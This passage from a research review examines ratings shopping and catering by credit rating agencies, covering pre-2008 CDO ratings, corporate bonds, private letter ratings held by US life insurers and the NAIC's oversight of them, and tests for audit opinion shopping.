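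Investors seemed to suspect ratings shopping. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches from deals that only one of the two agencies had rated. Griffin and colleagues use a slightly lower estimate, 0.04 points, to calculate that a second rating was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer of an average deal, or three times the typical rating fee of $500,000. Issuers therefore had good reason to buy a second AAA rating even though it appeared to repeat the first.

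The investors were wrong about which deals were safer. Griffin and colleagues recorded which deals had issued an event-of-default notice by June 2010. A CDO issues this notice when it fails one of the conditions in its prospectus, such as a test of whether its income covers its interest payments. Deals rated by only one of the two main agencies had about 0.28 times the odds of such a notice as deals rated by both. The figure was 0.37 after adjusting for the interest rate that investors had originally demanded, which should reflect any risks they could see.

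The downgrade records are less consistent. Deals that S&P rated without Moody's had about half the odds of a downgrade by S&P, but deals that Moody's rated without S&P did no better or worse than the others once Griffin and colleagues made the same adjustment for interest rates. They also found no clear difference in how often AAA tranches fell to the bottom of the scale. The poor record of dual-rated deals came mainly from those issued in 2006 and 2007. Earlier dual-rated deals had generally done as well as those with one rating, or slightly better.

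These results count against pure selection, but they don't show that getting a second rating made a deal worse. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought two ratings for marginal deals, or aimed dual-rated deals at less sophisticated investors. Only 11 percent of the AAA tranches had a single rating, so Griffin and colleagues examined how the agencies had arrived at the same rating on the dual-rated deals.

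### How two models gave one rating

For 716 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions that each agency had used. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30.3 percent on average, and their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57.2 percent. Griffin and colleagues then ran both sets of assumptions through a close replica of S&P's model. The share of a deal that qualified as AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points, which is large for a CDO because a junior tranche may make up only 2 to 5 percent of the deal. Moody's had the more lenient assumptions in 63 percent of cases.

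The agencies could still agree on AAA because the final rating did not have to follow the model. An agency might allow a larger AAA tranche than its model did if the deal had a skilled manager or extra protection that the model left out. Such adjustments can be legitimate, but an agency that sticks to its own standard has no reason to adjust more when a rival's model allows a larger AAA tranche.

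Griffin and colleagues found that each agency's adjustments depended on its rival's model. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P allowed about 7 points more than its own model did. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more than Moody's, Moody's allowed about 3.5 points more than its own model did.

Suppose a CDO is backed by $500 million of loans. Under Moody's model, 80 percent of the deal qualifies as AAA, but under S&P's only 70 percent does. The bank arranging the deal wants both agencies to rate the same senior tranche AAA.

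1. If both agencies keep to their models, the bank can sell $350 million with two AAA ratings. It could also drop S&P and sell $400 million with Moody's rating alone.
2. If S&P instead makes the typical adjustment of 7 points, the bank can sell 77 percent of the deal, or $385 million, with two AAA ratings.
3. The junior claims that protect the AAA investors shrink from $150 million to $115 million.
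4. If the loans later lose $125 million, the AAA investors lose $10 million. With the original protection they would have lost nothing.

If the issuer dropped S&P, that would be selection, and investors would at least see that a rating was missing. If S&P instead relaxes its standard, investors see two AAA ratings and no sign that the agencies disagreed.

S&P's adjustments also went down when Moody's model was the stricter one, which pressure to be lenient would not explain. Griffin and colleagues think the reason is that banks often designed deals around Moody's model. Suppose Moody's model allows 79 percent AAA and the bank sets the tranche at 80 percent. If S&P's model would have allowed 85 percent, S&P appears to have adjusted down by 5 points, although it only accepted the size the bank chose. Consistent with this, the actual AAA tranches differed from the size Moody's model allowed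 by an average of 6.5 points, and from the size S&P's model allowed by 8.4 points.

Deals with larger adjustments later did worse. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93 percent at S&P and 32 percent at Moody's. This counts against another possible explanation for the adjustments, that each agency had useful information that its model left out and that happened to match its rival's view. If that were so, deals with large adjustments should have held up well. S&P also tended to cut its ratings further than Moody's on deals where S&P's original assumptions had been stricter than Moody's. The agencies had agreed on the ratings when the securities were for sale, and afterwards they moved back towards their original disagreement.

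Catering fits this pattern better than selection does, though Griffin and colleagues could not fully rule out other interpretations. Even if the motives were innocent, the two ratings were not independent, so investors who counted them as two separate opinions were overconfident. Investors did not demand higher interest on deals with larger adjustments, and probably could not detect the adjustments.

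An earlier paper, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), measured the adjustments in 916 CDOs using data from one of the three main agencies. On average, the AAA share of a deal was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model implied. For the 20 percent of deals with the lowest AAA share under the model, the model allowed 42.6 percent and the adjustment added 26.8 points. For the 20 percent with the highest share, the adjustment was close to zero. The manager's experience and extra protections such as insurance did not explain the differences. The adjustments made deals of very different quality look alike, which would have suited banks that wanted a large AAA tranche in every deal.

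### Pressure from the banks

Griffin and colleagues quote two former Moody's managers who described the pressure to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had headed the group that rated CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities, said he had been able to refuse "just one particularly questionable deal". The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said banks were willing to "use the threat of dropping an agency" to get their way on whatever issue concerned them.

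Kolchinsky's example is a clear case of selection, and it shows why catering would follow. His refusal cost Moody's a fee, and the deal still got its ratings. Both men were speaking after the collapse, when former employees had reason to blame the system they had worked in, but a 2007 memorandum by Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, supports them. *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), an essay on competition law, discusses the memorandum. McDaniel wrote that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers gave their business to the agency that required the least protection for the highest rating, and that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since investors who already own a security do not want a downgrade either.

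If this pressure mattered, banks with more business to offer should have received better treatment. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared large and small issuers of private mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2006. Large issuers got AAA ratings on a greater share of each deal. When the market turned down, the prices of their securities also fell further, especially those issued between 2004 and 2006. If large issuers had received more AAA ratings because their mortgages were better, their securities should not have lost more value.

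Their results are consistent with rating agencies catering to valuable clients, as the models of fees and reputation predict. But investors may have noticed some of the added risk. He, Qian and Strahan later found that large issuers also paid higher yields, according to Griffin and colleagues.

### Why the two studies disagree

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that a single rating was a bad sign, while Griffin and colleagues, who studied different securities over a different period, found that it was, if anything, a good one.

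| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | Tranches held as collateral by 534 CDOs, at all rating levels | AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs |
| End of the record | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Share of tranches with one rating | 6% | 11% |
| Record of securities with one rating | More downgrades, after adjusting for type and year | Fewer default notices, and similar or fewer downgrades |

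Benmelech and Dlugosz's data end before most of the downgrades, so they include only the tranches that were downgraded first. Moody's made 8,109 downgrades in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008, counting repeated downgrades of the same tranche. Griffin and colleagues repeated their own analysis for CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, the kind whose collateral Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied, and still found that deals with two ratings did worse. The type of CDO therefore does not explain the disagreement.

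The level of the ratings may explain part of it. Only about a sixth of the tranches that Benmelech and Dlugosz analyzed started at AAA, and among those the disadvantage of having one rating instead of two was not statistically clear. Owlett's undergraduate thesis, *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering* (2016), summarizes a 2015 study in which He, Qian and Strahan examined AAA and lower-rated mortgage tranches separately. Among tranches below AAA, those with one rating lost more, which suggested selection. Among AAA tranches, the agencies nearly always agreed, which they attributed to catering. Selection and catering could therefore both have inflated ratings in the same market, with selection more visible in the lower tranches.

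In Owlett's own comparison of CDOs issued from 2009 to 2013, after the crisis, AAA tranches with two ratings did better than those with one. If that result holds up, the poor record of dual-rated CDOs before 2008 resulted from the boom of those years, and a second rating can regain its value when agencies are under less pressure.

Benmelech and Dlugosz show that a regulator had reason to look closely at mortgage-related tranches with only one rating. Their comparison does not measure how much of the extra risk in those tranches came from hidden ratings, because one honest rating is weaker evidence than two even if nobody shops. Griffin and colleagues examine the agencies' behavior more directly by comparing each agency's final decision with its own model, but they could not observe the conversations between banks and analysts. Neither team could identify the deals for which an issuer had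 asked an agency for a rating and then dropped that agency.

### The comparison with corporate bonds

Whether an issuer chose a lenient agency is easier to judge with corporate bonds, because a company may sell many bonds over time and several agencies may rate them. If a company shops, an agency that usually rates it half a notch higher than rivals do should be more likely to rate its next bond. Kronlund estimated these differences for each company and found this pattern. It was strongest for bonds with only one rating and for complex bonds that were hard to rate. Bonds whose ratings were too high by this measure were also more likely to be downgraded and to default.

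Kronlund's method has an advantage over counting ratings because it estimates the ratings that the agencies not chosen would have given. Investors in these bonds also protected themselves better than CDO investors did. They demanded higher yields on bonds whose ratings were biased upwards, whereas CDO investors demanded higher yields on the single-rated deals that turned out to be safer.

Some researchers doubt that shopping matters much for corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company can add a rating from Fitch, but it can't suppress an unfavorable one from Moody's or S&P. An issuer of structured finance can prevent a rating by withholding information about the assets. Corporate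 issuers may be able to shop through timing instead. Kronlund found that they often delayed less favorable ratings until after they had sold the bond, so a rating could become public too late to affect the price.

Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study a different effect of choice. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely.

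S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If the ratings had been too high but still ranked companies correctly, a careful investor would have kept most of the information, but the ranking had also become less useful.

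Selection is unlikely to explain the higher ratings, since Moody's and S&P were rating nearly every bond anyway. Ratings rose across industries where Fitch was strong, but the individual bonds that Fitch rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations.

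Becker and Milbourn tested in several ways whether Fitch had instead grown in industries where ratings were already changing for other reasons. Fitch's market share was not related to industry profits or the demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where its share was high, so those companies were not harder to judge. The results were also similar when they used only the part of Fitch's growth predicted by its 1995 market shares.

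Their findings are hard to apply directly to CDOs because Fitch was already a substantial competitor in structured finance early on. Competition also does not always make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, who found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. A regulator would need to know how issuers choose among rating agencies before expecting more agencies to improve ratings.

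### Other explanations for the collapse

Ratings could also have failed because the agencies honestly misjudged how often mortgages would default together. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that the CDOs in their sample held, on average, about 70 percent of their assets in securities backed by residential mortgages and home equity loans. Another 19 percent was in other CDOs, which also depended heavily on housing. About three quarters of the assets came from 2005 and 2006. Although each pool contained many securities, a national fall in house prices could damage most of them at once.

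Issuers also made the models' mistakes more costly. In a later summary of the research, Benmelech describes a software tool that S&P gave issuers for designing CDOs. It calculated how much collateral an issuer could remove while keeping the rating it wanted, so the issuer could search for the cheapest acceptable deal without asking an analyst. If the model underestimated the risk, deals built to its minimum requirements had no extra collateral to absorb the additional losses.

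This explanation accounts for the scale of the failure better than shopping does, and it also explains why securities tied to housing fell together even when several agencies had rated them. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang doubted that bad luck was enough to explain the collapse. They cited an estimate, based on market prices from 2003 to 2005, that losses that severe should occur only once in 763 years. But the investors who set those prices may have made the same mistake as the agencies, in which case such losses were much more likely than the estimate implied.

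Honest error does not explain the pattern of adjustments. The agencies used very different correlation estimates for the same deals, so they had reason to know the estimates were uncertain. A mistake common to both models would not have led S&P to make more generous adjustments when Moody's was more generous. Model error can also encourage shopping, because issuers who know that one agency's model underestimates a risk will choose that agency. Some issuers apparently chose S&P for this reason before December 2005.

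Misreported loans are another possible explanation. Griffin and colleagues cite several studies of lax lending and misrepresentation in the mortgage market. If lenders overstated borrowers' incomes or described investment properties as owners' homes, even an honest agency would have rated the securities too highly. Bad data could explain large losses on CDOs backed by mortgages, but it explains less well why two agencies reached such different conclusions about the same assets and then agreed on the rating.

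The agencies' own choices still inflated ratings substantially. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed its model and its published default standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have received BBB on average. BBB is still investment grade, so even the stricter rating would have been too high for the many AAA tranches that later fell to speculative grades. Catering can therefore explain much of the gap between the agency's model and its ratings, but the model's inputs must also have been wrong.

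The rules that tied capital requirements and permitted investments to ratings also gave investors a reason to want high ratings. An investor barred by these rules from buying risky loans directly could buy a AAA tranche backed by them and earn more interest than on an ordinary AAA bond, so it had little reason to question the rating.

Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that the rules can explain why issuers wanted so much AAA in particular. Money market funds could hold securities in any of the three highest rating categories, so AA would often have been good enough. They also note that US banks did not yet have to follow Basel II, the international capital rules that tied requirements more closely to ratings. Investors may instead have paid extra for AAA because they took it to mean "riskless". Whatever its source, this demand made a AAA rating more valuable to issuers, giving them more reason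 to shop for one. It does not explain why S&P and Moody's departed from their own models to provide it.

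## Testing whether investor payment helps: private ratings at life insurers

If agencies raised their ratings to win fees from issuers, a possible remedy is to have investors pay, as they did before the 1970s. Investors lose money on overrated bonds, so they should want accurate ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did not until July 1974, which allows a test of whether ratings depend on who pays.

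*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. General changes in the bond market should have affected both agencies, so the change in who paid S&P is the most likely cause. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees. The average increase was small, about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year.

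Comparisons between agencies are less conclusive because agencies differ in methods and staff as well as in who pays them. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers, ranked credit risk more accurately than Moody's and spotted default risk sooner. But the investment writer Klement describes a 2023 study by Qin and Zhou in which S&P predicted defaults better and raised fewer false alarms than Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors.

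*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) points to a period when S&P had almost no fees to win. Issuers sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of the 400 bonds in the main subprime indices to lose principal, and even more eventually did. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. Lucas concludes that S&P had lost its skill at credit analysis after decades of not needing it, and that changing who pays would not restore that skill.

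His evidence concerns old ratings that S&P was slow to lower, and an agency may have other reasons to delay admitting a mistake. The US Justice Department later sued S&P over its pre-crisis ratings, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion. But he is right that removing a motive to inflate ratings does not make an agency accurate. He would instead limit an agency's income from issuers to some multiple of what investors pay for its research, perhaps one to one, compared with about 20 to one at present.

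Lucas also argues that investors themselves want high ratings when regulators use ratings to set their capital requirements. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit investors who want the extra income without holding extra capital. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes research in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. This capital incentive exists on a large scale among American life insurers.

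### What a few notches are worth

States regulate life insurers under rules coordinated by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer must hold capital in case its investments lose money, and the amount for each bond is the bond's value multiplied by a charge that depends on its rating. Until 2021 there were six charges, so a AAA bond and an A-minus bond required the same capital, and insurers tended to buy the riskiest bonds within each band. The NAIC then introduced 20 charges, nearly one for every step on the rating scale.

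| Rating | Charge before the reform | Charge since year-end 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| A-minus | 0.39% | 1.02% |
| BBB | 1.26% | about 1.5% |
| BB-plus | 4.46% | 3.15% |
| BB-minus | 4.46% | 6.02% |

Suppose an insurer buys $100 million of a bond that deserves BB-plus. With an accurate rating, the charge is $3.15 million. If an agency rates the bond BBB, two notches higher, the charge is about $1.5 million, and the insurer has freed $1.65 million to invest elsewhere or pay to its owners. If the bond deserves BB-minus, a BBB rating frees about $4.5 million. (The full formula allows a discount for diversification, so the actual savings are somewhat smaller.)

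Lifting a BB-plus bond to BBB used to save $3.2 million, and the reform halved that saving. But the reform also gave insurers a reason to want better grades on bonds whose exact notch had not mattered before.

An insurer that wants this saving can judge the bond's risk for itself and demand a higher yield, while its regulator relies on the rating. The insurer is then like Rietberg's opinion shopper, who already knows the company's condition and wants the opinion for someone else. Policyholders are among those who stand to lose if the insurer turns out to have too little capital.

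### Ratings that the market cannot see

Insurers can use private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the party that paid and to those it chooses. The NAIC gives them the same capital treatment as public ratings. Most come from three smaller agencies: Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones. Specialized agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor. Moody's, S&P and Fitch together rated roughly 1,000, no more than in 2019.

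The investor does not always pay for these ratings. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, describes them as ratings disclosed only to the paying investor. But *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that agencies issue them to the issuer or to a narrow group of investors, and KBRA discloses that it takes fees from issuers and underwriters. Private ratings are therefore an imperfect test of investor payment, but a better test of what happens when the investor wants a high grade as much as the issuer does, whoever pays.

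Private ratings also make opinion shopping harder to trace. If an insurer or issuer gets a disappointing rating and goes to another agency, outsiders may never see the first rating.

*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, reports that life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or 12.2 percent of their bond portfolios. Drexler and Polacek report almost the same amount, $478 billion, but give the share as 8 percent because they divide by all the assets in insurers' general accounts, about $6 trillion. Li, Oh and Ricciardi divide by rated bonds alone, about $3.9 trillion.

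### The Columbia study and KBRA's reply

Li, Oh and Ricciardi used insurers' regulatory filings to compare privately and publicly rated bonds in the same NAIC rating category. They measured losses by other-than-temporary impairments, which are write-downs an insurer records when it no longer expects a bond to recover its value. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a loss, although the rates stayed below 1 percent.

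The researchers measured the gap in notches by estimating how impairments rise as public ratings fall, then finding the public rating whose impairment record matched that of the private bonds. That rating was two to three notches lower, so a private BBB carried about the same risk as a public BB-plus or BB. Insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings reflected this record.

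In a reply published by KBRA, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that impairments are rare and are not defaults, and that the study counts a tiny write-down the same as a huge one. They say the notch gap is inferred, and that the capital estimate applies it to every private rating although the strongest results come from speculative bonds, about 10 percent of the private portfolio. They also say the data do not identify the agency behind each rating, and that the extra capital, which they put at about $4 billion, is only 0.5 percent of what the industry holds.

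KBRA sells private ratings, but its objections can be checked against other research. Drexler and Polacek counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the lowest NAIC category, equivalent to a rating of CC or below. Among investment-grade bonds that insurers bought between 2020 and 2024, 0.43 percent of privately rated bonds defaulted per year, compared with 0.09 percent of publicly rated ones. So the gap appears even when impairments aren't used as the measure. Impairments may even be the better measure here, because a bond's NAIC category normally follows its rating, so an agency that is slow to downgrade will show fewer defaults. Cox and colleagues themselves note the Columbia finding that private ratings were downgraded less often.

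Drexler and Polacek also found no gap in default rates among speculative bonds. Each year, 0.80 percent of the privately rated ones defaulted, compared with 0.87 percent of the publicly rated ones. This contradicts the Columbia study about which ratings are inflated, but it does not support KBRA's case, since most private ratings are investment grade. Neither study includes enough defaults to settle the question. Drexler and Polacek's investment-grade figures are based on 34 defaults with private ratings and 53 with public ones.

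Another possible explanation is that privately rated bonds differ from publicly rated ones. They are more often secured by collateral, for example, and come from different industries. Gschossmann and colleagues therefore compared bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter, controlling for features such as maturity. The privately rated bond had a capital charge 1.9 percentage points lower, or $1.9 million on a $100 million holding. When a bond moved from a public rating to a private one, its charge also fell. Owners would be most likely to switch when they expected a better grade, so the drop may not be typical of private ratings in general, but it is consistent with opinion shopping.

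KBRA's arithmetic on capital is correct, but its choice of comparison makes the shortfall look small. By its figures, insurers hold about $753 billion in capital, or 868 percent of the regulatory minimum, so the minimum is about $87 billion. An extra $4 billion would raise that minimum by nearly 5 percent. The burden would also fall unevenly. Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers with more than half of their bonds in private ratings at the end of 2024, and nine more with between 30 and 50 percent. The estimate also comes from years with few credit losses.

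The Columbia study is still open to the objection that it does not identify the rating agencies. The Royal Gazette reports that KBRA and Morningstar say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings, but the study's data cannot be used to check whether either does. For the same reason, the study cannot separate selection from catering.

### Default risk or illiquidity

Some studies use yields to infer whether ratings are inflated. If a private BBB bond pays more interest than a public BBB bond, buyers must think it is riskier than its rating suggests. Drexler and Polacek found that private bonds paid an average of 1.26 percentage points more than public bonds with the same rating and similar terms. That is slightly more than the difference between public A-minus and BBB-minus bonds, which are three notches apart.

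But investors also demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and a credit rating measures only the risk of default. Drexler and Polacek estimated the two risks separately:

1. They compared defaults among private and public bonds with the same rating. Private ones defaulted 0.5 percentage points more often, about the difference between BBB and BBB-minus, so the ratings were inflated by roughly one notch.
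2. They examined nearly 160,000 sales by insurers to see how much the price suffered when more of a bond was sold. Selling the insurers' entire holding of a bond raised its yield by 0.36 points more if the rating was private. A further 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant, separated the two kinds of bond whatever the size of the sale.

Public BBB-minus bonds yield about 0.57 percentage points more than public BBB bonds, so one notch of extra default risk and 0.47 points for illiquidity together explain about 1.04 points of the 1.26-point yield gap. Attributing the whole gap to inflated ratings would give an estimate of three notches of inflation instead of one.

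The default gap was larger for safer bonds, at 1.3 points, which Drexler and Polacek equate to three notches. They describe this as a result for investment-grade bonds, but the sample included only the half of bonds rated BBB-plus or better, which excludes the two lowest investment grades. The overall estimate of one notch is also uncertain, since it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

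Once Drexler and Polacek took a bond's yield into account, knowing that its rating was private no longer helped to predict default. Buyers had apparently priced the risk correctly, so insurers were being paid for risks that their capital charges did not reflect. In the CDO market before 2008, by contrast, investors demanded more interest on the deals that turned out to be safer.

### Did the capital rule drive demand?

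Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information. That may often be true, but Drexler and Polacek found the largest yield gap, 2.2 points, on publicly issued bonds, which should involve less confidential information. They also reasoned that an insurer's need for confidentiality should not depend on how the 2021 reform affected it. To measure how much the reform would affect each insurer, they applied the old and new charges to its holdings at the end of 2017, when the planned charges were already known, and took the difference.

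Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases in capital charges bought more privately rated bonds from 2018 onwards. By 2021, each extra percentage point of increase was associated with an extra 11 percentage points of assets in privately rated bonds. Few insurers' increases differed by close to a full point. The most affected tenth faced an increase of 0.37 points and the least affected tenth 0.17, which implies a difference of about 2 percent of assets.

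Gschossmann and colleagues found a similar result in a different sample, and it was strongest among insurers with little spare capital. They also calculated that private-rating inflation canceled about half of the apparent fall in portfolio risk after the reform. But they attribute only about $33 billion of privately placed, privately rated debt to the reform, or 8 percent of life insurers' privately rated bonds, so most of the growth must have other causes. Zawacki (2026), an analyst at S&P Global, links the growth to the expansion of private debt markets and insurers' search for yield.

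In Drexler and Polacek's data, the difference between harder-hit and other insurers had disappeared by 2025. They suggest that new NAIC rules had made inflated ratings harder to get. But total holdings kept growing, so the other insurers may instead have caught up.

### The regulators' response

NAIC analysts reported in 2024 on 109 securities that NAIC staff had rated and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) quotes the analysts' warning that such ratings could "potentially lead to the undercapitalization of insurance companies". After the industry protested, the NAIC withdrew the report for more editing and has not reissued it.

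The comparison was unusually direct because each security had both a staff grade and a private rating. But insurers had the most reason to seek a private rating when the staff's grade disappointed them, so the sample probably overstates the average gap.

Since January 2022 the NAIC has required a rationale report for every private rating, in which the rating agency explains the deal, its method and the risks. The NAIC first enforced the rule at the end of 2024. Without a report, the insurer must submit the bond to NAIC staff for a rating or treat it like a CCC bond, with a capital charge of 23.8 percent. The rule gives regulators the reasoning behind the rating the insurer used, but not any less favorable rating it may have received.

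A stronger measure, due to start in January 2026, lets regulators contest an individual rating. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe the procedure:

1. A regulator or NAIC analyst identifies a rating that seems unreasonable, and a committee of NAIC staff decides whether to review it.
2. Insurers that hold the bond have 45 days to supply information, with a possible extension of another 45.
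3. The staff rate the bond themselves. They can proceed only if their rating differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
4. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes on whether to stop insurers from using the rating.

The three-notch threshold is high compared with the estimated inflation. In the earlier example, the insurer that got a BBB rating for a BB-plus bond would keep its $1.65 million saving, because the gap is only two notches. An insurer that loses a rating may also use another agency's rating of the bond, and the staff's rating applies only if there is none. The procedure therefore still leaves some room for ratings shopping.

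The power has hardly been tested. KBRA's *Private Credit* reported that the start had been delayed, and minutes the NAIC (2026) published in summer 2026 record a report that the power was "operational". By early December, no contested rating appears to have become public. The NAIC must publish an anonymous summary within 45 days of removing a rating, but the review before removal can take months. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect "very limited use" in any case.

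The threat alone may have had some effect. *NAIC proposal sees insurers snub debt rated by smaller agencies*, a Risk.net article, reported that insurers were already avoiding debt rated by smaller agencies because of the plan, and that bankers said some companies were finding it harder to borrow. Private ratings still grew through 2025.

The NAIC also plans to examine the agencies themselves. Sonnichsen and colleagues acknowledge that an agency currently needs only SEC registration to qualify. According to NAIC (2026) meeting materials, staff would rate selected securities independently and compare their ratings with the agencies', concentrating on the riskiest parts of the market. That should help them find bad ratings. They would also need to rate a random sample from each agency to learn how inflated private ratings are on average and which agencies are responsible.

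## Testing for shopping in audits: what the other auditor would have said

The NAIC's analysts could compare two judges' grades of the same securities, but audits rarely allow this comparison. A company has one auditor at a time, and an auditor it dismisses never reports on the accounts that the next one approves, so researchers have to estimate the opinion the other auditor would have given.

### The before-and-after test

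The earliest studies used the old auditor's last opinion as a substitute for what that auditor would have said if kept. *Do Publicly Traded Companies Engage in Opinion Shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts Chow and Rice's (1982) finding that, among companies with a qualified opinion, those that switched auditors were no less likely to get another than those that stayed. Smith (1986) examined 139 switches that followed an unfavorable opinion and suspected shopping in only five. Krishnan (1994) found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favorable than the old auditors' last ones. Researchers usually concluded that companies either did not shop or gained nothing by it.

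But last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would say this year. Suppose 100 companies had clean opinions last year and their finances have since worsened. If they kept their auditors, 60 would get a going-concern warning this year. Instead, all 100 switch, and the new auditors warn only 30. Switching halved the number of warnings, but a before-and-after comparison shows warnings rising from zero to 30, as if switching had made them more likely.

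The test also misses companies that shop by keeping a lenient auditor. Comparing companies that switched auditors with those that stayed, as Chow and Rice did, does not solve the problem, because some of those that stayed may also have been shopping.

### Lennox's two predictions

In Teoh's earlier theory, a company decides whether to change auditors by comparing the opinion it expects from its present auditor with the one it expects from a replacement. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, turned this comparison into a four-step test.

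1. Collect data on companies that changed auditors and companies that did not, and fit a model of the chance of an unfavorable opinion. The model uses last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new, and it lets new auditors react differently from old ones to the same facts.
2. Predict each company's chance of an unfavorable opinion twice, once as if it had kept its auditor and once as if it had hired a new one.
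3. Subtract the second chance from the first. If the result is positive, a new auditor is the better bet.
4. Check whether this difference predicts which companies change auditors, after allowing for other influences such as size, debt and rapid growth.

Lennox applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) report in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* that the companies would have received unfavorable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to switch auditors. When Lennox left out the companies that had kept their auditors, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

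The disagreement with the earlier American studies could have been due to the country rather than the method. American companies had to report a change of auditor promptly, along with recent disagreements and unfavorable opinions, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Lennox therefore repeated the test on American data from 1996 to 1998, excluding auditor resignations, with 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases where the company kept its auditor.

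This example applies the weights Lennox estimated from these data to an invented company. The company is at the 10th percentile for profit, the 20th for liquidity, size and growth, the 60th for the ratio of book value to market value, and the 80th for debt. These give it a score of −0.73, which the normal curve converts into the probability of an unfavorable opinion this year. An unfavorable opinion last year adds 2.07 to the score. A new auditor adds 0.17, but also subtracts 0.85 if last year's opinion was unfavorable.

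| | If last year's opinion was unfavorable | If last year's opinion was clean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unfavorable opinion from the present auditor | 90.9% | 23.1% |
| Chance of an unfavorable opinion from a new auditor | 74.4% | 28.6% |
| Effect of switching | 16.5 points better | 5.5 points worse |
| Predicted chance that the company dismisses its auditor | 14.5% | 7.5% |

The last row comes from the fourth step. The company's finances are the same in both columns, but it is about twice as likely to dismiss its auditor when a new one offers better odds of a favorable opinion. Even after switching, the company has a 74 percent chance of another unfavorable opinion, so researchers who call shopping successful mean only that it improves a company's chances.

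Across the American data, the estimated difference between the two auditors strongly predicted dismissal. Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17 percent, to opinion shopping. Switching lowered these companies' chance of an unfavorable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points, but raised it by 1.7 points for the other 686. Averaged over all the dismissals, the chance fell by less than 2 points, which helps explain why earlier researchers found nothing.

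The dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping also came later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. A company might wait until it is fairly sure what its auditor will say, or it might need the time to find a lenient replacement. It might also want to give the new auditor less time to discover problems.

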